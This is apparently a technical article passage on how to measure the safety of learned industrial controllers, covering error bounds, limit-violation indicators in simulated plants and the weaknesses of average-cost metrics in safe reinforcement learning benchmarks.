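The experiments support the switching mechanism but not the shutdown, which no reported run triggered. The stability proof for the combined design starts at the moment of the switch, so it shows little about the network's behaviour before then. Some details in the paper are inconsistent. It gives the machine's mass as both 6,000 kg and 4,836 kg, and puts the switch at about 80 seconds, although the disturbance that caused it came at 82 seconds.

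A related experiment shows why staying within a bound may be weak evidence of safety. In *LiDAR-Inertial SLAM-Based Navigation*, Heydari Shahna, Haaparanta and colleagues (2025) drove a 4,836 kg machine in a circle on soft, wet ground. They compared a controller containing an adaptive neural network with three others, including PID, the standard industrial control law, which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change.

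| Indicator | Network-based controller | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Settling time | 3.2 s | 5.8 s |
| Overshoot | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Steady-state error | 0.043 | 0.12 |

The network-based controller also beat the other two on all three indicators, although the paper reports only one value for each and no spread across repeated runs. Its error bound started at 0.30 m/s and narrowed towards 0.11 m/s, while the machine's target speed was only 0.38 m/s. That is a much looser test than the 0.02 m/s in the other study.

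The wheels slipped during the run, but their speed error stayed within the bound because the sensors measured how fast the wheels turned rather than how the machine moved over the ground. A machine could therefore slide towards a person while its wheels followed their target speeds.

Bounds can also stop a machine unnecessarily. Heydari Shahna (2025) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance*, which includes the switching design, that such a barrier ends operation at every breach, whether or not the situation is dangerous. In the reactor example, a 10 K error bound fits a target of 410 K, but with a target of 400 K it would stop the plant 10 K below the temperature limit.

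Stopping a controller is not always safe. If a cooling-water controller stopped sending commands when the water became too warm, the fan might stop when the plant most needed cooling. An error bound is useful for safety only if engineers derive its width from a safety limit and the plant has a safe fallback state.

### What two testbeds measure

Testbeds for comparing control systems mix safety indicators with many others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built one to measure how cybersecurity measures affect industrial control. It combines real control hardware with a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant with a heat-producing reaction. The simulation has 41 sensors and 12 actuators. Tang (2017), in *Key Performance Indicators for Process Control System Cybersecurity Performance Analysis*, lists 39 indicators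 in five groups:

| Group | Number | Indicators closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 15 | Reactor pressure, level and temperature; separator and stripper levels; unplanned stops |
| Computer network | 11 | Packet delay and loss |
| Computing resources | 4 | None directly |
| Industrial protocol | 7 | Packet delay |
| Data exchange | 2 | Delay between the plant's control hardware and the data server |

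Only the six in the first row describe the physical process in a way that bears directly on safety. Five are plant variables, which become safety indicators when compared with a limit. The sixth, unplanned stops, counts emergency shutdowns together with other interruptions. A typical experiment lasts 24 to 48 hours, which is far too short to estimate a rate of 0.1 demands a year.

Communication delays affect safety by reducing a control loop's stability margins. Below 40 °C, the cooling loop could tolerate almost six more minutes of delay before becoming unstable, so a few milliseconds from a firewall would make no practical difference. Tang notes that a moderate network delay may not noticeably affect the performance of a slow chemical process. A fast motor loop can tolerate much less delay.

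BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing framework, compares controllers on simulated buildings. Its indicators cover energy use, cost, emissions, peak demand, computing time, thermal discomfort and indoor air quality. Air quality is the closest to a safety indicator because it concerns what occupants breathe, but none of the indicators measures the risk of an accident.

The discomfort indicator usefully counts only how long and how far the temperature is outside a comfort range. The same calculation could use a safety limit instead. A single total would still hide some of the danger, since 1 K above the limit for ten hours and 10 K above it for one hour both give 10 K·h.

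### Early warnings and hidden excursions

Control-performance indicators are most useful when engineers follow them over time. They take little effort to calculate, cover every hour of operation, and can reveal deterioration before the plant nears a limit. McMillan recommends calculating several of them over a recent period and dropping older results, so that a long good record does not mask a new problem.

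Tracking error alone can fail to show deterioration that the controller is compensating for. As dirt builds up in a cooling tower, a controller might raise the fan speed from 60 to 95 per cent and keep the water at exactly 30 °C. The error would stay at zero while the plant lost nearly all its spare cooling capacity. McMillan's list includes the share of time that a controller's output spends at its limit, but this would start to rise only once the fan reached full speed, so fan speed itself would give an earlier warning.

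The main argument against these indicators is that averages hide rare excursions, and squaring the error does not reliably fix this. Of the two cooling controllers compared earlier, the one that reached 65 °C has a mean squared error of 0.27 K², and the one that stayed three degrees off has 9 K². The controller that broke the safety limit therefore still scores about 33 times better. Peak error, also on McMillan's list, does reveal the excursion, at 35 K against 3 K, but it covers only the period measured, which may not include an emergency.

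Better tracking can leave a plant with less protection if the owner responds by running the plant closer to a limit. Suppose the reactor temperature has a standard deviation of 3 K, and the owner sets the target three standard deviations below the 420 K limit, at 411 K. A learned controller cuts the standard deviation to 1 K, so the owner raises the target to 417 K. If the coolant pump then fails and the reactor warms by 1 K a minute, operators have three minutes before it reaches the limit instead of nine.

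## Measuring limit violations in simulated plants

Engineers can also measure limit violations directly in a simulator. They run the learned controller on a model of the plant hundreds of times under varied conditions and record each time a variable passes its limit. This lets them test the controller in situations that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. How well the results indicate safety depends on which feature of a violation the engineers measure and how closely the simulator resembles the plant.

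### Frequency, duration and depth

For a plant variable x with an upper limit L, the depth of a violation at time t is

v(t) = max(0, x(t) − L)

The depth is zero whenever the variable is within its limit. If engineers simulate N runs and run i lasts for a time τᵢ, five indicators follow:

Share of runs with a violation = (number of runs in which v(t) > 0 at any time) / N

Share of time in violation = (1/N) Σᵢ (time in run i with v(t) > 0) / τᵢ

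Mean depth = (integrated depth) / (total time in violation)

Maximum depth = largest v(t) in any run

Integrated depth = Σᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt

Mean depth needs a careful definition because some engineers divide by the whole running time instead of the time in violation. With their definition, a controller that spends 1 per cent of its time 1 K above the limit has a mean depth of 0.01 K instead of 1 K.

These indicators can rank two controllers in opposite orders. Suppose engineers test each controller on 100 ten-hour batches. Controller A exceeds the temperature limit by 1 K for 30 minutes in 20 of the batches. Controller B exceeds it in only one batch, by 20 K for one hour.

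| Indicator | Controller A | Controller B | Worse controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 20% | 1% | A |
| Share of time in violation | 1% | 0.1% | A |
| Mean depth | 1 K | 20 K | B |
| Maximum depth | 1 K | 20 K | B |
| Integrated depth | 10 K·h | 20 K·h | B |

If a runaway reaction begins 10 K above the limit, only B is dangerous, because one of its runs passes that temperature and none of A's do. An engineer who compared the two by the share of runs that exceed the limit would choose B, because its share is 20 times lower. Counting the runs that pass the runaway temperature would avoid this mistake.

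B would still be the more dangerous controller if the reactor had a trip at the limit. A would place 20 demands on the trip in 100 batches and B only one. But if the trip failed, the reactor would exceed the limit by 1 K under A and run away under B. With a trip that fails on one demand in a hundred, B would cause a runaway about once in 10,000 batches and A would never cause one. A count of simulated demands is therefore more useful alongside the temperature the reactor would have reached in each case without the trip.

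B's violation is also easy to miss, since another 100 simulated batches may well contain none.

### Individual and joint probabilities

Most plants have several limits, and a run is free of violations only if every variable stays within its limit at every moment. The joint probability of violation is the chance that this fails:

P(joint) = 1 − P(gⱼ(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every limit j and every time t)

Here gⱼ is the distance past limit j, so for a maximum temperature of 420 K it is T − 420. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) call this probability a key metric for controllers that learn under constraints. Their *PC-Gym* is a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers.

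The joint probability is at least as high as the largest individual probability and at most as high as their sum:

max pⱼ ≤ P(joint) ≤ Σ pⱼ

For given violation rates on each limit, the probability that a run breaks at least one limit depends on how often the same run breaks several. If a controller breaks each of three limits in 5 per cent of runs, that probability is 5 per cent when the same runs break all three and 15 per cent when no run breaks more than one.

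Both patterns appear in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020), which reports tests of a learned controller on two simulated processes. In a chemical reactor, the controller broke the temperature limit in 41 per cent of runs and the volume limit in 3 per cent. It broke at least one of the two in 44 per cent, so hardly any run broke both. In a tank where bacteria produce a pigment, it broke one limit in 77 per cent of runs and another in 24 per cent. It broke at least one of them in 82 per cent, so about 19 per cent of runs must have broken both.

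Like extra limits, a longer batch raises the chance of at least one violation. If a ten-hour batch has a 0.1 per cent chance of being in violation at any given minute, the expected time in violation is 0.6 minutes per batch. If the 600 minutes were independent, 45 per cent of batches would contain a violation. But temperatures change slowly, so violations usually last a while. If each lasts 30 minutes, only about 2 per cent of batches will have one. Converting a probability per moment into a probability per batch therefore requires knowing how long violations last.

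Engineers often use the upper bound in reverse when they design a controller. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, wanted a joint probability of at most 0.1 per cent across three limits, so they allowed each limit a third of that. They then calculated how far the average run should stay from each limit:

margin = √((1 − p) / p) × σ

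where p is the allowed probability and σ the standard deviation of the variable. The formula holds for any distribution with that standard deviation, which makes it very cautious. For p = 0.00033 it gives a margin of about 55 standard deviations, while a normal distribution would need only 3.4. Mowbray and colleagues therefore multiplied each margin by a factor between 0 and 1 and searched for the values that best balanced output against violations.

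### The price of fewer violations

Pan and colleagues simulated a reactor that receives feed during a four-hour batch. Substance A turns into B, releasing heat, and B turns into the product C, absorbing heat. Every 24 minutes the controller sets the feed rate and the temperature of the cooling jacket. It has to produce as much C as possible while keeping the reactor temperature below 420 K, for safety, and the volume below the vessel's 800-litre capacity. Three parameters of the reactor model vary at random from run to run.

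The controller uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. For each limit, another network estimates the worst future violation if the controller takes that action. The controller picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those for which the networks predict no violation. This helps the controller avoid actions that are harmless at first but make overheating unavoidable an hour later.

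The controller still broke a limit in 44 per cent of runs because the predictions are imperfect and the reactor varies. Pan and colleagues then tightened the limits by requiring the controller to stay a margin inside them. A search procedure adjusted the margins until about 90 per cent of simulated runs had no violation.

| Controller | Runs with any violation | Product at end of batch |
|---|---|---|
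| MPC with a nonlinear model | 66% | 714 mol |
| Q-learning, original limits | 44% | 680 mol |
| Q-learning, tightened limits | 9% | 532 mol |

Tightening the limits reduced output by 22 per cent compared with the same method under the original limits, and by 25 per cent compared with MPC. In the pigment process, it reduced the share of runs with violations from 82 to 1 per cent and lowered the final pigment concentration by only 2 per cent.

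The 66 per cent for MPC is not a fair measure of MPC in general, because the version tested respects the limits only on average, as Pan and colleagues explain. When the most productive plan runs along a limit, random variation pushes roughly half of the runs over it. An MPC with its own safety margin would have been a fairer comparison.

A figure of 9 per cent is also not low for a hazardous reactor. At one batch a day, it would mean 33 violations a year. If the plant had a trip at 420 K, that would be 33 demands on the trip a year, while the cooling plant in the earlier example could tolerate only 0.1. The figure also doesn't measure how far each violation exceeded the limit, and because the limits apply only at the 24-minute steps, a temperature peak between two steps would not count. It does show that the search procedure met the 10 per cent target the researchers had chosen, on the simulator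 where they had tuned it.

Mowbray and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a simulated tank of microalgae that produce lutein, a yellow pigment. Their two key performance indicators are the process objective, which rewards lutein and penalises wasted nitrate and abrupt control changes, and the probability of satisfying all limits jointly. They report that probability both as the share of test runs without a violation and as a statistical lower bound that accounts for the limited number of runs.

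| Controller | Runs within all limits | Process objective |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller with margins | 100% | 15.2 |
| Schedules calculated in advance | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 |
| MPC with a nonlinear model | 15% | 11.6 |

Each result comes from 500 runs. The learned controller's objective value was about 8 per cent worse than that of the schedules, which followed a fixed plan regardless of conditions in the tank. MPC did badly on both indicators, mainly because random variation often pushed the process to a point where its optimiser could find no solution. MPC planned without allowing for that variation, and Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced methods do allow for it.

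The learned controller violated no limits in 500 runs, but that is too few runs to confirm a target violation probability of 0.1 per cent. A controller with three times that probability would still have a 22 per cent chance of completing all 500 without a violation. The limits in this study cover the amount of biomass, the supply of nitrate and the ratio of lutein to biomass. They protect production more than people, so most violations would be task failures.

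### Similar time in violation, very different depth

The disagreement between controllers A and B also occurs in published results. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained networks to adjust the output of a simulated 320 MW molten-salt-cooled nuclear reactor as grid demand changed. The controller had to keep two temperatures in the secondary salt circuit within limits that changed over time. These limits are meant to reduce wear from repeated heating and cooling, and the simulated plant has a separate passive safety system for accidents.

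During training, the controller lost a fixed amount of reward for each time step in violation. The researchers set this penalty by hand in some versions, while in others the training algorithm raised it as long as the controller kept breaking the limits. The researchers tested each version on 30 runs.

| Version | Time in violation | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted penalty, network without memory | 0.15% | 0.00003 |
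| Adjusted penalty, network with memory | 8.0% | 0.0016 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.2 | 9.2% | 0.26 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 37% | 0.67 |

The second and third versions spent almost the same share of time in violation, but the third version's violations were about 160 times deeper. An engineer who saw only the time figures would think the two nearly equal. The training penalty did not reflect the difference either, because it was the same for slight and large violations. Sun and colleagues introduced the depth indicator for this reason. However, they give no unit for it, and their formula adds up one temperature gap per run without specifying which moment in the run the gap is taken from. The values are therefore useful for comparing versions, but not for judging whether any of them would damage a pipe.

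Even for the best version, the average of 0.15 per cent doesn't show how many runs had violations. All 30 runs could have been in violation for 0.15 per cent of the time, or 29 could have had no violations and one could have been in violation for 4.5 per cent of the time. The difference matters to plant operators because a single bad run may be the result of a demand pattern that the controller cannot handle.

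The constraint experiment in *PC-Gym* shows how easily the two shares can be confused. Bloor and colleagues trained two controllers for a stirred-tank reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 K and 327 K. One was rewarded only for how well it followed a target concentration. The other also lost reward in proportion to how far the temperature went outside the range. Over 50 runs, the reported violation probabilities were 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with it. An MPC with perfect knowledge of the process, including future disturbances, had no violations.

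The paper's formula defines these figures as shares of runs, but a share of 50 runs must be a multiple of 0.02, and these are not. They would fit limit violations in 218 and 1 of 3,000 time steps, the total if each run had the standard 60 steps. The penalty clearly helped, but on this reading the controller with the penalty broke a limit in one run out of 50. That is 2 per cent of runs, almost 70 times the published 0.03 per cent.

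The same problem arises in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025), which studies a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Plants usually run such reactors by a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "increase the feed until the total mass reaches a set value". In the new method, a network chooses the 14 numbers in the recipe, including target temperatures and the settings of conventional PID controllers, and those controllers then run the reactor. For comparison, Brandner and Lucia also trained networks to control the feed and the cooling water directly.

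One limit applies to the adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature the reactor would reach if it lost all cooling and the remaining material reacted. This variable is particularly useful for safety because it rises when unreacted material builds up in the vessel, even while the actual temperature is still normal.

In 50 test batches, none of the three recipe networks broke a limit, and their batches finished on average more than an hour sooner than those of a manually tuned recipe. Under the best network with direct control, 1.54 per cent of recorded states violated a limit, an average of 6.3 states per batch with a reported spread of about 2. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least 46 of the 50 batches must have contained a violation, because more clean batches would have made the spread wider. Brandner and Lucia don't report how far the limits were exceeded, so it is unclear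 whether any of these violations would have mattered.

The 1.54 per cent is probably also too favourable to direct control, because the researchers chose the network using the same 50 batches on which they report its results. They trained 288 such networks, of which only 58 completed all 50 batches in the time allowed. Only two of those violated limits in less than 5 per cent of states, and the researchers picked the better one. Testing it on new batches would give a fairer estimate.

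### Errors in the simulator

A small error in a simulator can cause a large error in the estimated number of violations. Suppose a reactor's simulated peak temperature averages 414 K, with a standard deviation of 2 K between batches. If the peaks follow a normal distribution, 0.13 per cent of batches will exceed a limit of 420 K. If the real reactor's peaks are 3 K hotter than the simulated ones, 6.7 per cent will exceed it, about 50 times as many. Simulating more batches wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

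The simulated peak temperature would be off by only 3 K, so engineers should report how close the runs came to the limit as well as how many stayed within it. With a simulator accurate to within 3 K, a hundred runs without a violation would be reassuring if they all peaked below 405 K, but would mean little if several peaked at 419 K, because the simulator's error could hide a violation.

Training makes the problem worse because reinforcement learning exploits the mathematical properties of the model it trains on, as Mowbray and colleagues warn. They also note that researchers often test a controller on the same model they trained it on, effectively assuming that the model is perfect.

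Their own method addresses this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They fitted it to data from 32 simulated batches and trained the controller on the fitted model, with a penalty for entering states where the model's predictions were uncertain. They then tested the controller on the original equations, which they call the real process. The results were almost the same as on the training model, with no violations in either case and objectives of 15.29 and 15.23. This is better than testing only on the training model, but the "real" process was still a simulation and had supplied the training data, so any effect left out of its equations would be absent from both tests.

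Sun and colleagues trained on a simplified reactor model because their detailed simulator takes days to calculate a single change in power, too slow for the hundreds of thousands of steps that training requires. For a harder test, they then tried a controller on the detailed simulator, where they also had to limit how fast the controller could change the power. It followed demand well at first, but as one of the temperatures approached its limit, the controller began to oscillate, which made other parts of the plant unstable.

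The researchers suspect the simplified model was at fault. They had fitted it to data in which power demand changed smoothly, so it probably missed how sharply the reactor's power can respond to abrupt control actions. The controller acts most abruptly near a limit, which is where the simulator's accuracy matters most for a violation indicator. The depth and time figures in the table above all come from the simplified model and show no sign of the instability.

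Simulators can also leave out what happens after a violation. If the model behind controller B's test did not include the runaway reaction, the temperature would rise 20 K above the limit and return to normal an hour later. The log would show only a brief violation, even though a real plant would have lost the reactor. Engineers should count a run as an accident once a simulated variable passes the point at which harm begins, and disregard any recovery.

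### The choice of disturbances

A violation probability is an average over the situations in the test, weighted by how often each occurs:

P = Σ wₖ pₖ

where wₖ is the share of runs with situation k and pₖ the probability of a violation in that situation. Consider a controller that breaks a limit in 0.1 per cent of normal runs and in 30 per cent of runs in which a pump fails. If pumps fail in one run out of a hundred, the overall figure is 0.4 per cent. Without any pump failures in the test it would be 0.1 per cent, and with failures in half of the runs it would be 15 per cent, although the controller is the same throughout.

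The studies above vary reaction parameters, starting conditions, measurement noise and power demand. Their violation figures do not cover a failed pump, a stuck valve or a faulty thermometer, the kinds of event a hazard study would put first. Some of the variation is also mild. Mowbray and colleagues used 5 per cent uncertainty in the parameters, which they describe as a common lower bound for such processes. They expect their controller to do worse if a batch starts in a state unlike those in training.

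A disturbance only slightly outside the training range can change which controller looks better. In another *PC-Gym* experiment, Bloor and colleagues trained one controller with the SAC algorithm and another with DDPG to hold a reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 K and 370 K. The table shows how far each fell short of the MPC that had perfect knowledge.

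| Feed temperature after the jump | Shortfall of SAC | Shortfall of DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training range (average of 10 tests) | 77 | 139 |
| 375 K, outside the range | 525 | 408 |

Within the range, SAC did better than DDPG because it reacted strongly to the change. At 375 K, only 5 K beyond the range, the same strong reaction caused a large spike in the reactor temperature, and the more cautious DDPG did better. The shortfall measures control performance, not violations, but a temperature spike like this can break a limit.

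Engineers can make simulated results more useful by reporting them separately for each situation, including every relevant scenario from the hazard study. Engineers at a plant whose pumps fail twice as often as the test assumed can then double the weight for pump failures in the formula. They could not learn from the overall figure of 0.4 per cent alone that three-quarters of the violations came from pump failures.

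## Average cost and training violations in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers to earn reward while respecting limits. Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks, and usually judge safety only by the average cost of a run. This average is easy to compute, but it can stay low even when a controller breaks a limit in every run.

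### The constrained Markov decision process

Most benchmarks describe a task as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state, the controller's action and chance. At each step t, the controller sees the state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and earns a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c, which is never negative, and a budget d. Training then looks for the control rule that solves

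maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The left side of the constraint is the expected cumulative cost, where E is the average over all the runs the controller could produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.7 per cent of one at the start, although it would harm a plant just as much. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, defines the constraint with discounted costs but reports undiscounted totals, which are more useful for judging safety.

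The cost function determines what the budget limits. If each step above a temperature limit has a cost of 1, the undiscounted total is the number of steps in violation. If the cost is the distance above the limit, the total is that distance summed over the run. If only the first violation in a run has a cost of 1 and all other steps have a cost of 0, the expected cost is the share of runs with a violation, and a budget of 0.001 allows one such run in a thousand.

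Keeping cost separate from reward means that nobody has to guess in advance how much reward a violation is worth. Many methods, known as Lagrangian methods, adjust that price during training:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (Cₖ − d))

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost, Cₖ is the average cost measured in training round k, and η is the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this rule is an integral controller, the "I" in PID, acting on the violation. It reacts late and overshoots, so the cost tends to swing above and below the budget during training.

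### What a budget allows in a single run

Suppose each minute above a reactor's temperature limit adds 1 to the cost, a batch lasts 600 minutes, and the cost budget is 25. Controller X spends 20 minutes above the limit in every batch. Controller Y stays within the limit in 95 of every 100 batches, but spends 400 minutes above it in each of the other five.

| Indicator | Controller X | Controller Y |
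|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 20 |
| Batches with a violation | 100% | 5% |
| Value at risk, 95% level | 20 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% level | 20 | 400 |

Both controllers have the same expected cost and meet the budget, although X breaks the limit in every batch and Y occasionally breaks it for hours. Because costs can't be negative, the budget d does restrict extreme runs a little. At most d/m of runs can cost m or more, so no more than 6.25 per cent of batches could spend 400 minutes or more above the limit. The formula doesn't restrict how many batches can have violations of a minute or so.

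The last two rows of the table are tail measures, which describe the worst runs. Value at risk at the 95 per cent level is the smallest cost that at least 95 per cent of runs do not exceed. It is zero for Y because the bad batches all fall within the worst 5 per cent of runs. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of that worst 5 per cent, so it includes the bad batches. It takes far more data to estimate than an ordinary average, since only one run in twenty contributes to it. Tomilin and colleagues test each controller on 128 runs, so the worst 5 per cent would be about six runs.

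Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, impose a stricter requirement on their controllers, that the state stay within its limits at every step of every run. This amounts to a cost budget of zero, because non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. It is also closer to what a safety limit means in a plant. Tomilin and colleagues name nuclear reactor control as a field with no margin for error, though their benchmark tests only expected cost. When a rare event such as a pump failure can push the plant over a limit whatever the controller does, no controller can meet the every-step requirement, and a limit on the joint probability of violation is more realistic.

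Checking safety run by run can greatly change a result. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested one controller on a simulated robot arm in 600 runs. The controller reached its goal in 81 per cent of runs, but did so without a safety violation in only 9.5 per cent of runs.

### Industrial tasks and robot tasks

The violation figures from most of these benchmarks do not transfer to industrial plants, because the benchmarks simulate robots.

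| Study | Simulated tasks | Industrial? |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeOR-Gym* | Production scheduling, blending, compressor maintenance, power grids, stock control | Yes, mostly planning |
| *CRAX* | Robots that walk, push blocks or reach for targets | No |
| *CSPO* | Walking and navigating robots | No |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | A vehicle in a lane and a quadrotor drone under a ceiling | No |

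*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated tasks, called environments, from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling. A controller might decide each hour how much liquid nitrogen to make, or each day which compressor to take out of service. These are real industrial decisions, but they are made a level above the control of valves and fans, which can overheat a reactor within minutes.

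The costs also measure more than safety. In the chemical production tasks, part of the cost is the size of any correction the simulator makes when the controller outputs an impossible action, such as a batch larger than the available stock. The cost therefore includes actions that the simulated plant never carried out. In the compressor task, the cost combines late maintenance, which can lead to a breakdown, with failure to meet demand. A cost of 20 could come from harmful failures, task failures or both.

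### Scoring reward against cost

To rank eight training methods, Ramanujam and colleagues first keep those that are Pareto-efficient in each environment, meaning that no other method achieves both a higher reward and a lower cost. They then combine the two into a weighted score:

S = αR − (1 − α)C

R and C are the reward and cost, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each environment, and α is the weight on reward. S is calculated for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. The method with the highest S over the largest part of that range counts as the best.

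A Pareto-efficient method can still be unsafe, because the method with the highest reward is always Pareto-efficient, however high its cost. TRPOLag, the method with the best overall record, was Pareto-efficient in seven environments but met the cost budget of 25 in only five, so it exceeded the budget in at least two of the environments where it was Pareto-efficient.

Another problem with the weighted score, which Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge, is that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards. Three hypothetical methods show how strong this effect can be.

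| Method | Reward | Cost | Rescaled reward | Rescaled cost | Share of α values won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Middling | 120 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 62% |
| Reckless | 140 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 34% |

Only the cautious method meets the cost budget of 25, but it wins over almost none of the range. The reckless method's cost is so high that it stretches the scale until costs of 200 and 20 look almost the same. Without the reckless method, the cautious one would beat the middling one over about half the range, although neither method's results would have changed. A plant should apply the safety limit first and compare rewards only among the controllers that meet it.

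Nearly all the benchmark's tasks are deterministic, so an optimisation program can calculate the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues count an environment as solved if a method comes within 35 per cent of that reward and keeps its cost below 25. At least one method managed this in five of the eight cases in their main comparison. The three unsolved cases were blending and two versions of chemical production scheduling, which are the closest of the eight to a process plant.

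Each score is an average over only ten runs. Results generally varied little between runs, but this is expected in a deterministic environment and does not show that a controller can handle disturbances. In one version of the compressor task, which includes random machine failures, some methods varied much more from run to run.

### Violations during training

Two methods can produce equally safe controllers after very different numbers of violations along the way. Tomilin and colleagues measure the difference with an indicator they call cumulative violation:

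Cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, C(t) − d) dt

C(t) is the average cost per run after t steps of training, and T is the length of training. A training violation value of 0.5 means that the excess over the budget, averaged over all of training, was half the budget. The area under the reward curve measures learning speed, scaled so that a method that reached the best final reward immediately would score about 1.

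One benchmark study compared four methods on the easiest level of eight robot tasks. P3O, which raises a penalty when violations persist, learned fastest on average, scoring 0.59 against 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. It also violated the budget most on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded it. On a task where a humanoid robot must walk no faster than 1.41 m/s, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. All four methods finished that task within budget, so a table of final results would have shown no difference in safety. Only FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout training, and it barely learned the task.

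Cumulative violation can be zero even when a controller breaks limits during training. If every training run had 1,000 steps and 24 of them broke a limit, the average cost would be 24, just below a budget of 25. Over the 500 million steps that Tomilin and colleagues use for training, 12 million steps would break a limit, and the cumulative violation would still be zero.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, look at how training recovers once the cost goes over budget. Their method makes larger corrections when the cost responds weakly to changes in the network and gentler ones when it responds strongly. They define three indicators:

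- Violation frequency is the share of training rounds with an average cost above the budget, ignoring the first 30 per cent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within budget.
- Reward preservation describes how much of its reward the controller keeps during the recovery.

On a simulated humanoid, the method needed an average of 2.3 rounds to recover where the cost responded weakly and 6.2 where it responded strongly, while keeping 99 to 100 per cent of the reward. Time to safety counts these training rounds, so it does not measure how quickly a plant returns to a safe state. Each round covers many runs, and the training algorithm changes the network between them.

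Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody. Operators who install a network with fixed parameters should judge it by the violations it causes after installation. Training violations matter when the network learns on real equipment, for instance when engineers adjust a simulator-trained controller on a pilot reactor. Full training on a plant is not feasible, because 500 million steps at one action every ten seconds would take 158 years. Any learning on real equipment would have to be much shorter, so its early violations would matter most.

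Violation frequency leaves out those early violations, which the method of Zhang and colleagues deliberately permits. The method starts with a budget near the controller's current cost and tightens it gradually, which avoids large swings. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real reactor each early violation could be a demand on the trip. For learning on real equipment, engineers should count every violation from the first step, without subtracting a budget.

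Adding limits after training is also risky. Tomilin and colleagues trained networks for reward alone, then continued training with methods designed to stay within a budget. On a difficult robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS was over budget at the end, although the same approach helped on a walking task. A plant that first trains a controller for efficiency and adds safety limits later could have the same problem.

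### Averages that exclude safe runs

Some indicators average only over the runs that contain a violation, so they can get worse when a controller becomes safer. Suppose a reactor exceeds its temperature limit in ten batches out of 100, nine times by 1 K and once by 10 K. If retraining the controller eliminates the nine small violations, the average violation rises from 1.9 K to 10 K.

| Indicator | Before | After |
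|---|---|---|
| Batches with a violation | 10 | 1 |
| Mean violation over violating batches | 1.9 K | 10 K |
| Mean violation over all batches | 0.19 K | 0.10 K |
| Largest violation | 10 K | 10 K |

The mean over violating batches is more than five times as high as before, even though nine batches improved and none got worse. Conversely, a controller with one large violation could improve this indicator by adding many small ones. The mean over all batches avoids this problem because it equals the share of batches with a violation multiplied by the mean over those batches. The mean depth used for simulated plants also averages over violations alone, so engineers should always report it with the share of time in violation.

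Time to safety has the same weakness, because Belouadah and colleagues average it over violations. A method with one violation that lasts ten rounds scores 10. With nine more violations of one round each, it would score 1.9 and seem to recover five times faster. Violation frequency would show the extra violations, as long as they came after the first 30 per cent of training.

### The worst run and the worst network

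Yun and colleagues report the largest violation in any run as well as the share of safe runs. In their first task, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to either side but must stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane, so following the path perfectly would break the limit. They trained ten networks with each method and tested each network on 1,000 runs, giving 10,000 runs per method.

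| Method | Typical sideways tracking error | Runs within limits | Worst sideways violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 8.12 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 0 m |
| SAC-Lag (Lagrangian) | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.03 m |
| CPO (limits the change at each update) | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 76.94 m |
| The study's own method | 0.53 m | 100% | 0 m |

CPO had more than twice as many safe runs as SAC-Lag, but its worst violation was 75 times as large. The small-penalty method and the study's own method had the same tracking error but opposite safety records. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAC-Lag and CPO because they were designed to keep average cost within a budget, not to meet a limit at every step.

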